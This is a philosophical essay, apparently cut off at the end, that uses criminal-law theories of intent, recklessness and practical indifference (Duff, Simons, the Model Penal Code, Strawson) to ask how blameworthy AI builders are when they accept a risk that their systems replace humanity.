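# Practical indifference to humanity's survival and how blameworthy it is

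## Four builders and four grades of fault

Practical indifference, as the legal philosopher Antony Duff uses the phrase, is a lack of proper concern for other people's interests that lies in what someone does, overlooks or leaves undone, not in what they feel. Lawyers and moral philosophers developed the idea for small-scale wrongs, with one culprit and one or a few victims, but it also bears on threats to humanity's survival.

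Suppose someone who builds advanced AI systems thinks those systems may one day replace humanity. The builder does not want that or work towards it, but does nothing to stop it. They pay for no safety research, look for no safer design, and would not give up a month's lead over a competitor to improve the odds. Something seems wrong with this person, but neither intent nor recklessness quite fits. The builder does not plan to hurt anyone and, if they have barely thought about the odds, may not even be gambling in the ordinary sense. This raises the question of whether indifference is a separate fault, and whether it can be as blameworthy as intent when everyone's survival is at stake.

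Four hypothetical builders are making the same AI system, and each believes it has about a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone and leaving AI in humanity's place.

- The intender wants that to happen, thinks the world would be better for it, and builds with that aim.
- The reluctant intender wants something else, say a future full of minds that never suffer, and believes it cannot come about while humans are around. This builder aims at replacement as a means, counts the deaths as a terrible cost, and would take another route if there were one.
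- The worried risk-taker wants humanity to survive and goes ahead anyway, perhaps from fear that a rival would do worse. This builder spends real money and time on lowering the risk.
- The indifferent builder is not aiming at replacement, would be content either way, and spends nothing.

The reluctant intender has a counterpart in criminal law theory. In *Rethinking the Role of Intentional Wrongdoing in Criminal Law*, Gregory Antill describes wrongdoers who do harm as a necessary means to a goal but remain committed to finding other means, even burdensome ones. Judging by their public statements, real developers are harder to classify than any of the four builders.

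### The ladder

The best-known scheme for grading faults like these is in the *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, published it in 1962. More than two-thirds of US states have adopted it in whole or in part, according to research that Antill cites. The code has four grades of fault, and each can be illustrated with an example from driving.

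A person causes a result *purposely* when causing it is their "conscious object". Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a man who drives straight at a neighbour he hates, wanting to hit him, as Courthouse News reported. Her example comes from the US Supreme Court's *Borden v. United States* (2021), a case about which crimes count as violent felonies.

A person causes a result *knowingly* when they are "aware that it is practically certain" to follow from what they do. Kagan's example is a getaway driver who sees a pedestrian in the way and keeps driving. He would prefer a clear road, but he knows the car will run the pedestrian over.

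A person acts with *recklessness* if they "consciously disregard[] a substantial and unjustifiable risk" and doing so is a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. In *Should the Model Penal Code's Mens Rea Provisions Be Amended?*, the law professor Kenneth Simons (2003) gives the example of a speeding driver who sees a pedestrian and tells his passenger that he can probably miss the pedestrian, and that it's worth the risk anyway.

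A person is *negligent* if they should have been aware of such a risk but were not, and this failure was a gross departure from reasonable care. Simons gives the example of a driver who backs out of his driveway without paying attention and runs over a child.

Someone who was not even negligent is not at fault, however bad the result. In *Punishment and Blame for Culpable Indifference*, Simons (2014) imagines a driver who pulls out of a driveway late at night and unknowingly kills a drunk neighbour lying under the car. The driver has done nothing culpable, because he took all due care.

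The Supreme Court in *Borden* listed the four grades "in descending order of culpability", and under the Code proof of a higher grade always suffices where the law requires only a lower one. The grade greatly affects both the charge and the sentence. Killing someone purposely or knowingly is typically murder, while killing recklessly is often only manslaughter. According to Antill, the US federal sentencing guidelines recommend life for first-degree murder, 27 to 33 months for reckless manslaughter, and 10 to 16 months for negligent manslaughter.

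The grades of fault only partly follow the size of the risk. As Simons points out, a gunman who fires from far away, knowing he will probably miss, still acts purposely if he is trying to kill. So the builder who intends the harm belongs in the highest grade even if the chance of causing it is one in ten.

### Why the indifferent builder has no rung

The reluctant intender also belongs in the highest grade, because aiming at a death as a means is still aiming at it, and regret does not change the grade. The other two builders are far from practically certain that people will die, so neither acts with knowledge. If the risk is substantial and unjustified, both are reckless. They get the same grade because they hold the same belief about the danger and go ahead, even though one is trying hard to keep people alive and the other does not care whether they live.

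An indifferent builder's grade of fault can change with what the builder believes, even if the attitude stays the same. A builder who never thought about the danger would be negligent. One who was sure that everyone would die, and carried on for the sake of the product, would be acting knowingly. The same lack of concern can occur at any of the three lower grades, so it does not correspond to any single one.

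Simons traces this to how the grades are defined, since none of the definitions includes how much the person cared. Purpose depends on what the person was trying to bring about. The other grades depend on what the person believed or, for negligence, should have believed.

This can produce odd rankings. Simons compares two manufacturers. One studies the safety of a design thoroughly and wrongly concludes that its benefits slightly outweigh its dangers. The other does no research because it wants to get the product to market. The careful firm ranks higher on the ladder because it knows more about the danger, yet Simons judges it less culpable. His 2003 essay makes a similar point with two babysitters. One never checks whether the baby is safe and so is unaware of any risk. The other knows that leaving the baby on a bed for a minute carries some risk, and unreasonably does it anyway to help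 another child. On the ladder, the attentive babysitter is reckless and the one who never checked is only negligent. By the same logic, the worried risk-taker, who has thought about the danger for years, could rank one grade above an indifferent builder who never bothered to find out.

A defender of the Code could fairly reply that recklessness is not purely a matter of belief, because a jury must also decide whether the risk was unjustifiable and whether taking it was a gross departure from proper conduct. The word "disregards" may also matter. Simons cites *People v. Reagan*, a 1999 case in which New York's highest court found employers not guilty of reckless endangerment over a dangerous pressurised water pipe. The employers had consulted city officials and warned their workers to keep away from the pipe, and the court reasoned that people who take steps to avert a risk have not disregarded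 it. On that reading, the worried risk-taker might not be reckless. But it is unclear how far the reasoning applies to someone who, like the worried risk-taker, takes precautions and knows that the remaining risk is still substantial. Even on the generous reading, making an effort can lower a careful person's grade of fault, but making none does not raise the indifferent builder's, unless the case counts as murder by extreme indifference.

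The gap is also partly deliberate. Simons writes that the Code's preference for recklessness as the minimum grade expresses the "classic liberal idea" that culpability rests on a conscious choice to do wrong. Definitions based on belief are also usually easier to apply and leave jurors less room to import their own values. Concern enters earlier, in the reasons for ranking the grades as they are. According to The ALI Adviser, the American Law Institute's site, Kagan explained in *Borden* that recklessness and negligence are less culpable because they involve insufficient concern with a risk, whereas purpose and knowledge involve a deliberate choice to do harm. On that reasoning, insufficient concern is always the lesser fault, no matter how little concern a person has.

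The indifferent builder might instead claim to have done nothing. Under the Code, failing to act is usually not a crime unless the law imposes a duty to act, so a stranger who hears about the danger and ignores it commits no crime. But the builder did act, by making the system, and failed to take precautions in doing so, like a driver who doesn't check the mirror.

### Blame, wrongness and damage

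How much blame the builders deserve is a separate question from whether it was wrong to build the system. The philosopher Erin Kelly argues in *What is an excuse* that the two judgments have different standards, since a person can act wrongly and still not be to blame. Two people who are both to blame can also differ in their fault. T. M. Scanlon, in a passage that Antill quotes, observes that harming someone intentionally and harming them negligently are both generally impermissible but differ in "the kind of fault".

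If nobody is entitled to run a one-in-ten risk of killing everyone, all four builders act impermissibly. Since the system and the odds are the same, it is hard to see how one builder's act could be more impermissible than another's, but they may still deserve very different amounts of blame. If instead the risk is justified because every available alternative is more dangerous, neither the worried risk-taker nor the indifferent builder is reckless, since recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk. The indifferent builder is just lucky to have done something defensible without caring whether it was. Such a person should not face criminal liability but may still deserve moral criticism because, as Simons argues, people are often right to blame someone for a vicious attitude even where it led to no wrongful act.

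A builder can also be blameworthy without doing any damage. If the system turns out to be harmless, none of the four has hurt anyone, but the intender still tried to end humanity. So it makes sense to compare the builders now, before anyone knows the outcome.

### What blame responds to

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) contains the most influential proposal for what the amount of blame depends on, if not on how forbidden the act was or how much damage it did. Strawson asked whether blame would still make sense if prior causes settled every human action, and he approached the question through ordinary feelings between people, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness.

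Strawson's central example is someone stepping on another person's hand. The pain may be just as bad whether they do it by accident while trying to help, in contemptuous disregard of the victim's existence, or out of a wish to injure. But the victim will resent the accident less, because resentment is a reaction to "the good or ill will or indifference of others towards us", as shown in their actions. People demand a certain degree of regard from one another and resent its absence. When the victim is somebody else, they feel indignation on that person's behalf, and he thought the demand for regard now extends to everyone. Philosophers call what these reactions respond to *quality of will*.

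Strawson's account already covers indifference, which he names next to ill will as one of the things people resent. It also helps explain why the indifferent builder's most natural excuse, "I didn't mean to," sounds so weak. That excuse normally softens resentment because it suggests that the person had regard for others and something else went wrong, such as a slip or missing information. The indifferent builder can truthfully say that he didn't mean to kill anyone, but this doesn't suggest that he had any regard for them, so it softens resentment much less.

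Strawson does not settle how bad indifference is, though. His example of the hand contrasts an accident with both contemptuous disregard and the wish to injure, but he never ranks those two against each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) notes that the lecture has little sustained discussion of blame itself, and later philosophers disagree about whether blaming is a judgment, an emotion, a change in attitude to the wrongdoer, or a form of protest.

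Strawson and the thinking behind the Code disagree about what blame depends on. In the Code's approach, blame follows choice, so what matters is what the builders did given what they believed, and no grade of fault is missing. Strawson holds that blame follows quality of will. On his view, the worried risk-taker and the indifferent builder differ in exactly what determines blame, and a scheme that gives them the same grade ignores that difference.

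### Three things "survival" can mean

Regard has to be for someone, so it matters who would lose what if AI replaced humanity. "Humanity's survival" can mean that the people now alive are safe from being killed, that the species continues, or that humans stay in control of their own affairs.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. A disaster could kill billions and leave enough survivors to rebuild. The species could also end without violence if people in a world where machines supplied the company and did the work had fewer and fewer children, until the last generation died of old age. Or people could live comfortably and raise families for centuries while AI systems made every important decision and no vote or protest could change any of them.

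The victims differ in each case. Killing wrongs particular living people, and homicide law was made for that. If humanity dies out peacefully, the missing people are those who never came to exist, and it is contested whether anyone can wrong them. Strawson's demand for regard does not obviously extend to them. If humans lose control, living people keep their lives but lose their say over the future, which looks more like a coup than a murder.

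A builder's indifference can be just as selective. Someone might be horrified by a single death but not mind if humanity died out in three hundred years. The four builders share a one-in-ten chance of killing people, and the comparison with homicide is closest for killing. A builder who was indifferent only to a gentle extinction like this, or only to who is in charge, would have to be judged separately.

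## What practical indifference is

Duff developed the idea of practical indifference while trying to say what makes someone reckless. English judges in the early 1980s disagreed about this. Some held that a reckless person must know about the risk, while others thought it was enough not to care whether there was one. In *Kimber*, the Court of Appeal held that an attitude of "couldn't care less" was recklessness in law. In *Caldwell* (1981), the House of Lords, then the highest court for English cases, held that a person could be reckless simply by giving no thought to an obvious risk. In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability* (1990), Duff defends a version of the view that not caring is enough.

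The judges disagreed, much as the Model Penal Code and Strawson do, over whether blame depends on choice or attitude. When someone knowingly hurts another person, both views usually lead to the same verdict, because the choice to go ahead also shows that they found the victim's injury acceptable. The views diverge when someone doesn't notice the danger. Nobody can choose to run a risk they don't know about, but failing to notice it may still reflect how little the victim matters to them.

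### An attitude in the action

Duff thinks indifference is more than a feeling someone has at the moment of the crime, which is how people who reject it as a legal fault often picture it. He agrees that courts should ignore a mere feeling, because criminal liability should depend on what people do. To show that indifference is more than this, he first looks at awareness, which his opponents accept as a basis for liability.

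A driver can be aware of her speed and of the bend ahead without thinking the words "there is a bend ahead". Her awareness shows in how she steers and brakes, what she would say if a passenger asked, and what would surprise her. The thought "this might kill someone" can also cross a person's mind without amounting to knowledge. So awareness is largely a pattern in what people do and how they react. Duff argues that seeing this should make it easier to accept that indifference is the same sort of pattern.

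Duff's main example is the Scottish case of *Miller and Denovan*. Two young men robbed a man, and one of them, Miller, hit him on the head with a piece of wood hard enough to kill him. The court convicted Miller of murder, holding that an attack this violent could show "wicked recklessness" even if he never considered that it might kill. Duff starts with the easier version, in which Miller did realise the danger. His attack would then have displayed "an utterly callous indifference to his victim's life". This describes the attack, and would be true whether Miller felt excited, frightened or nothing at all.

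Duff thinks it would make no significant moral difference if Miller had been so intent on the robbery that the danger never occurred to him. In his view, someone could hit a man that hard without noticing that he might die only if they didn't care at all whether he did. A jury doesn't have to look for a further state of mind behind the attack, because attacking someone like that without noticing the danger is itself a way of being indifferent to his life.

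Duff also has a more everyday example. A bridegroom misses his wedding because he is in the pub with friends, and he explains to the bride that it slipped his mind. If blame followed choice alone, this ought to help him a good deal, since he never decided to stand her up. The bride will be unimpressed, and Duff thinks she is right. Had the man cared about her at all, he could not have forgotten. (Duff makes an exception for a sudden emergency, which might drive even a wedding out of a reasonable man's head.)

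### Three ways of showing it

Duff's general test for recklessness is whether a person's conduct displayed "a seriously culpable practical indifference" to the interests it in fact threatened. A person can display this indifference by knowingly taking a risk, failing to notice an obvious one, or acting on an unreasonable belief, but none of these always displays it.

Knowingly taking an unjustified risk is the clearest case of practical indifference. However, Duff describes someone repairing a roof who throws debris off it, knowing that a passer-by could be underneath but probably isn't. If the debris injures someone, Duff finds it harsh to group the roofer with people who show utter disregard for others' safety, and calls the fault conscious negligence instead.

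Taking precautions doesn't by itself prove proper concern either. In the case of *Shimmen*, an expert in a Korean martial art was showing off to his friends by aiming a kick to stop just short of a shop window, and he broke it. His defence was that he had eliminated as much risk as possible by planning to miss by two inches instead of two millimetres. Duff replies that it isn't reasonable to take even a slight risk with someone else's window merely to impress one's friends. The worried risk-taker has a better reason for going ahead than Shimmen had, but whether a builder who spends money on safety shows proper concern also depends on how much danger is left and why the builder is taking that risk.

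In *Caldwell*, a man who had done some work for a hotel's owner and had a grievance against him got very drunk and set fire to the hotel at night, with about ten guests inside. Somebody discovered the fire and put it out before it did serious damage. Caldwell said the danger to the guests had never crossed his mind. Under the House of Lords' definition of recklessness, not having thought about an obvious risk was no excuse. Duff believes this went too far, because it matters why a person failed to notice. He suggests that jurors ask whether someone who acted like that could have missed the risk for any reason other than not caring about it.

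Duff thinks the answer is different for Miller and Caldwell. Miller meant to injure a man badly, and serious injury is so closely connected to death that nobody who cared about the man's life could have overlooked the connection. Caldwell meant only to damage property, and might have been too absorbed in his revenge to think about the guests. So Duff would not have convicted him of recklessly endangering life, leaving aside whether drunkenness should count against him. This verdict seems generous, because a hotel at night is full of sleeping people, and by the reasoning Duff applies to the bridegroom, an arsonist who cared about them at all would have remembered they were there.

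Two other fires show more clearly what the *Caldwell* definition got wrong. In *Elliott v C*, a court reluctantly held that a fourteen-year-old girl of limited intelligence was reckless when she burned down a shed, although she would not have seen the risk even if she had thought about it. She lacked the ability to see the danger, which is different from lacking concern. In the other case, a sailor named Faulkner went to steal rum from his ship's store, lit a match to see, and started a fire that destroyed the ship. He could have foreseen the fire, but Duff calls him grossly negligent rather than reckless. One reason is that the fire endangered Faulkner too, which makes it easier to believe that he wasn't indifferent to it.

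A builder who had never thought about extinction could likewise argue that the disaster would have killed them too, so the oversight can't have come from not caring. This argument has some force, but less if the builder would not have cared about their own death either, or if the danger was humans losing control and the builder expected to do well anyway. It doesn't help a builder who knew the odds.

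Duff's third route is acting on an unreasonable belief that there is no risk. In his example, from the law of rape, a man uses force to overcome a woman's resistance and says afterwards that he firmly believed she was consenting, because her husband had told him she would pretend to struggle. In *Morgan*, the House of Lords held that such a belief ruled out rape if the man sincerely held it, however unreasonable it was. Duff disagrees, arguing that someone who sets aside what the woman herself is plainly expressing, on another man's word, treats her right to decide as unimportant, even if he is sincere. For Duff, whether a belief is reasonable depends partly on what the person is about to do with it. A guess that would be harmless in an onlooker can be contemptuous in someone about to act on it in a way that could harm another person. English law has since moved towards Duff's view and now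 requires a defendant's belief in consent to be reasonable.

So a company founder who was certain that a system was safe, because colleagues with shares in the company said so, and who brushed aside test results pointing the other way, could still be practically indifferent. The founder would have to show that they had formed the belief in the way that someone mindful of other people's lives would form it. An honest mistake after a proper investigation would be a good defence. (A builder who has the facts right but thinks humanity's end would be no loss is making a mistake about value, which is a separate problem.)

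### Dread and caring too little

Practical indifference lies in conduct, so a person can dread a disaster and still be indifferent to it in this sense. A builder might lie awake worrying about killing everyone, say so in interviews, and still refuse the safety team two more weeks of testing because a rival is about to launch. The dread may be genuine, but if it never affects what the builder makes, funds, checks or postpones, it does nothing to protect the people in danger. It can even count against the builder, because it suggests the builder knew about the risk.

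Someone could also care in practice while feeling very little. Simons remarks that Mr Spock, the mostly unfeeling character in *Star Trek*, would not deserve a harsher punishment for that. A builder who felt no warmth for humanity but gave people's lives their full weight in every decision would not be practically indifferent. Feelings are still some evidence of practical concern, because people who dread an outcome usually do something about it, though what they do may be hard to see from outside.

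Simons clears up another ambiguity in the word "indifferent." Someone who is indifferent between watching television and going for a walk has no preference, and this kind of indifference can't be mild or extreme. But American murder law refers to "extreme indifference" to human life, so the word must also have a sense that comes in degrees. Simons takes this sense to mean caring less than one should. A mildly indifferent person gives other people's interests substantial weight, though somewhat too little, while an extremely indifferent person gives very little weight to a very serious harm.

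The indifferent builder in the earlier example is indifferent in both senses: content either way and unwilling to give up anything. But a person can have a preference and still care far too little. Some builders might sincerely say, if asked, that they want humanity to survive, yet refuse to put up with a month's delay to make survival more likely. They would be extremely indifferent in Simons's sense, even though they aren't neutral. Saying "I'd much rather everyone lived" answers only the charge of having no preference, though it sounds like a complete defense.

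How much someone cares also has to be judged from their desires and aversions together, not as a single quantity. Simons borrows the philosopher Holly Smith's phrase "a reprehensible configuration of desires and aversions". She argues that a strong concern for one's own welfare isn't bad as long as equally serious aversions to harming others hold it in check. The same applies to wanting to be the first to build something. Two builders could be equally ambitious, but only one would be at fault if the other would stop when the danger got too high.

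### Attitudes that change nothing

Some bad attitudes a person has while acting are not part of what they did. Simons argues that criminal courts should count an attitude only if it influenced whether or how the person committed the wrong.

Simons applies this to remorse, hope and pleasure. In *People v. Roe*, a case about a fatal game of Russian roulette, a dissenting judge argued that the defendant's remorse weighed against a finding of extreme indifference. The majority disagreed, and Simons thinks they were right, because the defendant's feelings after the shot don't change the attitude with which he fired it. Simons also would not punish a reckless driver more for hoping that a pedestrian will die, unless the hope made him drive more dangerously, such as by swerving closer. Similarly, hoping that nobody gets hurt doesn't count in a driver's favor if he would have driven exactly the same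 way without that hope.

The hardest case is a killer who is surprised to find that he enjoys brutality. He would have done the same things without the pleasure, so the pleasure seems irrelevant. Simons concedes that the killer could have stopped once he noticed his enjoyment, but doubts that this justifies a much heavier sentence.

By this standard, a court shouldn't punish a builder who privately hopes that machines will inherit the Earth but takes every precaution that someone devoted to humanity would take. Ordinary moral blame is wider and can also cover attitudes. Simons imagines his son accidentally running over a neighbour's cat, finding the body amusing and posting a picture of it on Facebook. He would reproach the boy much more for the picture than for the accident. But he separates blame for a callous attitude from blame for a wrongful act that expresses one. Practical indifference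 concerns blame for acts and omissions, so the builder isn't guilty of it despite his hopes.

Sarch (2017), in *Who Cares What You Think?*, accepts the theory that people are criminally culpable to the extent that their actions manifest insufficient regard for others, and asks what "manifest" means. In one of his examples, Ted wants to bomb a mosque, but a CIA agent bribes him $10,000 not to, and he paints his fence instead. Ted has a deplorable character but has committed no crime. In another version, Ted can't get explosives, so he sprays anti-Muslim slurs on a public building. He is guilty of that, but Sarch denies that his willingness to do something far worse makes him as culpable as a bomber.

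Sarch argues that an attitude can cause an act without counting toward the offender's culpability. In his example, Jack and Jill each use software that skims fractions of a cent from other people's bank accounts, and each takes $500 in total. Jack thinks of it as a prank and would do nothing worse. Jill hates everyone in her community and would kill them if she could, but she is ill and far away, and this is the most harm she can do. Her hatred causes the theft, but Sarch thinks the two are roughly equally culpable in criminal law, since they did the same small harm without any justification. His account combines a causal condition with a principle of lenity from the philosopher Gideon Yaffe, under which we assume that an offender differs from a law-abiding person as little as the conduct allows.

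Many people will want to blame Jill more, and morally they may be right. As Sarch reads it, the theory of legal scholars Larry Alexander and Kimberly Ferzan implies that her reasons would make her much more culpable in law too. The lenient approach would judge builders by the precautions they skipped, given the odds of disaster they believed in. Blaming them for what they would have done if disaster had been certain would go further.

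### Can anyone be indifferent to a risk they never noticed?

The oldest objection to Duff came from lawyers he calls orthodox subjectivists, among them the English criminal law scholar Glanville Williams. They hold that a person can be indifferent to a risk only after realising it exists. Their deeper reason is that people make an action their own by choosing it, and someone who doesn't know about a risk hasn't chosen to run it. At worst they have failed to make a choice they should have made, such as to take care, which is a lesser fault.

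Duff answers that Miller did make a choice, to attack a man violently. Miller would have noticed the danger if he had cared about his victim's life, and he could have avoided it by not hitting him, so it is fair to hold him responsible for it. The indifference was Miller's own, as much as his beliefs and intentions were, so this does not mean judging him by the mind of an imaginary reasonable man, as subjectivists fear.

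English law took the opposite approach in *R v G* (2003). According to Oxford University Press's *Chapter 13 Interactive key cases*, two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to some newspapers behind a shop, threw them under a wheelie bin and left. They expected the papers to burn out on the concrete, but the fire spread and caused £1 million of damage. The House of Lords overruled *Caldwell* and held that a reckless person must be aware of the risk. Duff's test would probably have cleared the boys too, since an eleven-year-old can misjudge a fire without being callous. But the new rule also protects adults who fail to notice a danger because they don't care about it. Crosby (2008), in *Recklessness*, objects that awareness-based definitions miss people who behave with callous disregard for others and never consider the effects. She proposes examining why the person gave the risk no thought, which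 is very close to Duff's question.

Duff later changed his description of the fault. His *Two Models of Criminal Fault* (2019) draws on German law, where a person can count as intending a harm they foresaw as possible and accepted. He now proposes that reckless people endorse a risk as worth taking for the sake of what they are doing, while merely negligent people don't endorse it and are pained to find out about it. He still thinks that a violent attacker who fails to notice the danger of death can display this kind of endorsement.

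The new wording fits some of the builders awkwardly. The worried risk-taker, who has weighed humanity's survival and decided that the gamble is worth it, seems to endorse the risk most literally. The indifferent builder may never have weighed it. Duff recognizes part of this problem, noting that treating a harm as a price means seeing it as a reason against acting, and that a sufficiently indifferent person might not see it as a reason at all. It would be odd if this made the indifferent builder less culpable. Duff also suggests that people who think a harm unlikely and hope it won't happen may be better described as showing "advertent negligence" than as "reckless". That could describe the worried risk-taker, who believes there is a nine-in-ten chance that everyone will survive and badly wants that to happen.

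The philosopher Alexander Greenberg makes a more basic criticism in *Awareness and the recklessness/negligence distinction* (2023). He argues that nobody can endorse a risk without being aware of it, because to accept a risk is to respond, however badly, to a reason against acting, and people can respond to a reason only if they are aware of the fact behind it. Suppose you are hammering, unaware that you might break through your neighbour's wall, and you stop because the doorbell rings. You haven't stopped because of the danger to the wall. In the same way, someone unaware of a risk can't have accepted it.

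Greenberg agrees with Duff that awareness need not be a conscious thought. A driver who changes down a gear as she nears a roundabout is aware that she needs to, even if she is thinking about something else. But Greenberg objects that Duff conflates not caring enough about something in general with accepting it on a particular occasion. If a man fails to notice that his partner is uncomfortable while he tells an embarrassing story about her, this can show that he doesn't care enough about her discomfort in general, but it doesn't mean that he accepted it on that occasion. Greenberg's later paper, *Consciousness and Cognitive Mens Rea* (2026), returns to how consciousness matters when a crime requires knowledge or awareness.

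This seems to be a good argument against endorsement, but a much weaker one against practical indifference. Greenberg grants that an attacker's failure to notice the danger can plausibly show that he doesn't care enough about his victim's life, and Duff's 1990 account requires little more than that. Greenberg has a different objection to the older account. Duff distinguished recklessness, which involves indifference to a particular risk or to particular people's interests, from negligence, a less specific failure to pay attention. Greenberg sees little difference between them when something serious is at stake. He thinks that if a lapse of attention might lead to someone's death, and the person who lapsed was able to pay attention, the lapse is just as serious as being indifferent without noticing the risk.

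That may be too strong for a tired driver who looks away for a second. It is more convincing for someone who has spent years building a potentially lethal technology. They have had plenty of time to ask whether it could kill people, and absent-mindedness becomes a less plausible explanation for the failure as time passes.

Greenberg also argues that awareness matters because it gives a person an extra opportunity to respond to a danger. In his example, a man breaks someone's window by performing a martial arts move right next to it, knowing the risk, while a woman breaks one by felling a tree without noticing where it will land. She may well be at fault, because she could have paid more attention, but he already knew about the danger and could have responded to it. The argument is plausible, since a bridegroom who remembered his wedding and ordered another round would be worse than the one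 who forgot. But Greenberg claims only that awareness makes a person more culpable when everything else is equal. A builder who knew of the danger and fought hard to reduce it differs in much more than awareness from one who never bothered to find out.

The indifferent builder believes there is a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone, so on any view this builder is aware of the risk. The dispute matters for a builder who never looked into the danger. On Duff's view, that builder may have the same fault as the one who knew, while orthodox subjectivists would call it negligence at most.

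### Punishing people for their character

Another worry is that attitudes belong to people more than to actions. If courts can convict someone for indifference, they may end up convicting them for being a callous person.

A German case from 1988, which Duff discusses in his 2019 article, shows how this could happen. A man knew he was HIV-positive and had been warned about unprotected sex, but he had it anyway without warning his partners. Nobody could prove that he had infected any of them, so the question was whether he had attempted to cause them bodily harm. That depended partly on whether he had accepted the possibility of infecting them, and the court held that judges could look for evidence of this in his character and past life. Officially, his character was only evidence of his attitude to the risk, but the fear is that in practice people are convicted for their character.

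Duff replies in the 1990 book that jurors don't need to find a general trait of indifference, because they are judging what one particular action displayed. A usually considerate person can act with indifference, and a callous one can take proper care. Simons makes a similar point about killing. If someone loses his temper and kills without justification, his previously spotless record has no obvious bearing on the punishment he deserves, and neither does another killer's long history of being mean.

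Intention also has to be connected to the act, so this problem isn't unique to indifference. In a case that Sarch adapts from earlier philosophers, Dennis and Charlie each plan to kill their uncles and go for a drive to think about it. Dennis happens to see his uncle and shoots him. Charlie, lost in thought, drives carelessly and kills a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Charlie planned to kill his uncle and did kill him, but he is not a murderer, because he wasn't carrying out his plan when he hit him. Lawyers don't treat such cases as a reason to abandon the concept of intention.

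Indifference is often harder to prove than a plan, which may leave evidence such as a shopping list or a message to an accomplice. The evidence of indifference is mostly what someone failed to do, such as run a test, so jurors may rely on their impression of the defendant. If a brash founder and a soft-spoken one skip the same test for the same reason, they are equally indifferent, but jurors may be more likely to see indifference in the brash one.

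### Leaving the fire to burn

Those gaps raise the question of when doing nothing is a fault. The House of Lords considered this in *R v Sheppard*, a case about parents who "wilfully" neglect a child by not getting medical help. Lord Diplock said that the prosecution must prove either that the parent knew the child's health might be at risk, or that the parent's ignorance was due to "not caring whether his child's health was at risk or not". Duff endorses this approach to unnoticed risks in general. A distracted parent may miss a sudden illness, or one with few symptoms, without being indifferent. If the child's need is obvious and goes on for long enough, distraction is no longer a believable explanation.

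Parents have a duty to look after their children because they are parents, but AI builders have no such relationship with humanity. For them the closer precedent is *Regina v Miller*, which the House of Lords decided in 1983. Miller, a different man from the Scottish robber, was squatting in an empty house and fell asleep while smoking. He woke to find his mattress on fire, moved to the next room and went back to sleep, and the house caught fire. He told the police he had nothing to put the fire out with, so he just left it.

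Miller had started the fire by accident, which on its own would not have made him guilty of arson. The House of Lords upheld his conviction because he did nothing about the fire after he found it. Lord Diplock saw no reason why criminal conduct should not include a failure to do what one can about "a danger that one has oneself created". The person must also have the state of mind that the crime requires while failing to act. Miller did, because he was reckless about the further damage the fire would do once he had found it.

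So the duty can arise even if the person did nothing wrong in creating the danger. In Simons's moral counterpart, if you bump someone into the path of a speeding bicycle through no fault of your own, you should try to save them from injury, even at some risk to yourself. Suppose a builder trains a system in good faith and only later learns that it could kill people. The builder may have been blameless until then, but carrying on as before after learning of the danger is like going to sleep in the next room.

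A builder whose own system is the danger therefore can't stay out of the matter by neither aiming at humanity's replacement nor trying to prevent it, though someone who has no part in AI perhaps can. The lack of a known way to make the system safe doesn't excuse doing nothing. Miller had no water, but he could have gone for help, and a builder can withdraw a system, delay its release or warn people about it. The duty is to take the measures available, and a builder who tries hard and fails has not shown indifference.

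A builder's duty is less clear when the danger comes from somebody else's system. A small company that has added nothing to its rivals' abilities can fairly say that it didn't create the danger. A company can't say this as easily if rivals copied its discoveries or cut their own testing short to keep up with it. *Regina v Miller* involved one man and one mattress that was already alight, so it gives little guidance about a danger that many companies create together, that may be years away, and that will probably never come about. A court might well refuse to extend the precedent that far. The moral argument depends less on precedent, but it too weakens as a builder's share in creating the danger shrinks.

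Even when a builder has a clear duty to act, doing nothing is not always indifference. It depends on the reason, as it does when nobody noticed the risk. A builder might do nothing because every available measure seemed likely to make things worse, for example by giving the lead to a more careless rival. Someone who really had this reason would presumably have looked hard for other measures first, and would act if a better one turned up.

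## Inferring indifference from the risks a person takes

A builder who did nothing can usually give a good reason afterwards, and outsiders can rarely check it. The risks the builder took are easier to establish. Legal theorists have developed two ways to infer from a risky choice how much the person cared about the harm. The first is to consider whether the person would still have acted if they had been certain of the harm. The second is to compare the risk numerically with what the person stood to gain.

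### The certainty test

German law has no grade of recklessness, as Duff explains in *Two Models of Criminal Fault*, so lawyers must decide whether a person who knowingly took a risk acted intentionally or negligently. The German criminal lawyer Reinhard Frank proposed the first test in 1890. According to Puppe's *Der Vorstellungsinhalt des dolus eventualis* (1991), Frank held that people act intentionally if they would have gone ahead even knowing that the harm would occur, and only negligently if that knowledge would have stopped them.

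Puppe compares this test to the one lawyers use for causes. To find out whether something caused an accident, they imagine that it was absent and consider whether the accident would still have happened. Imagining that a person was certain of the harm likewise removes his hope, because he could no longer tell himself that it would probably be all right. If he would have acted anyway, the hope made no difference to what he did. The test therefore fits well with Simons's view that such hopes earn a person no credit.

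The American law professor Alan Michaels revived the idea in *Acceptance* (1998). He proposed that a reckless person "accepts" a harm if they would have acted even had they known it would happen, and that such a person is as culpable as someone who acts knowingly. Michaels applies this test only to people who are already reckless. It is useful only for distinguishing among people who took an unjustified risk, because many blameless people would pass it too. Simons points out that someone who drives 700,000 miles over a lifetime can predict at least one faultless accident that damages another person's property. Most drivers would accept that and keep driving, and nobody thinks them callous.

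If extinction were certain, three of the four builders would still go ahead. The two intenders would do so because they are aiming at the deaths, and the indifferent builder would have no reason to stop. The worried risk-taker would stop, because even the most careless rival could do no worse than certain extinction. An Austrian court decision in the legal database JUSLINE describes an attitude like the indifferent builder's using what lawyers call Frank's second formula, under which the person is resolved to act however things turn out.

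This separates the worried risk-taker from the indifferent builder, which the Model Penal Code's grades could not do, but only because the example stipulates that the indifferent builder would be content either way. Real people who care very little about humanity might still stop if extinction were certain, because they would die too or because they would have no customers left.

### The marksman at the fair

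Two early objections to Frank's formula were that the person never actually had to choose whether to cause the harm for certain, and that psychology has no laws precise enough for a court to determine what they would have chosen. According to Puppe, an example that the jurist Lacmann published in 1911 defeated the formula, which neither objection had done.

A man at a fair bets his companion that he can shoot a glass ball out of the hand of the girl who runs the shooting gallery. He knows that he is a mediocre shot and that he might hit her hand or arm. He shoots anyway, planning to drop the rifle and disappear into the crowd if he hits her.

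A man fires a gun to win a bet, knowing that he might hit a girl. If he had known that he would hit her, he would certainly not have fired, because he would have lost the bet, so by Frank's formula he is merely negligent. Yet German lawyers largely agree that he can't plead mere carelessness, since he calmly considered the possibility of injuring her and made arrangements only for himself.

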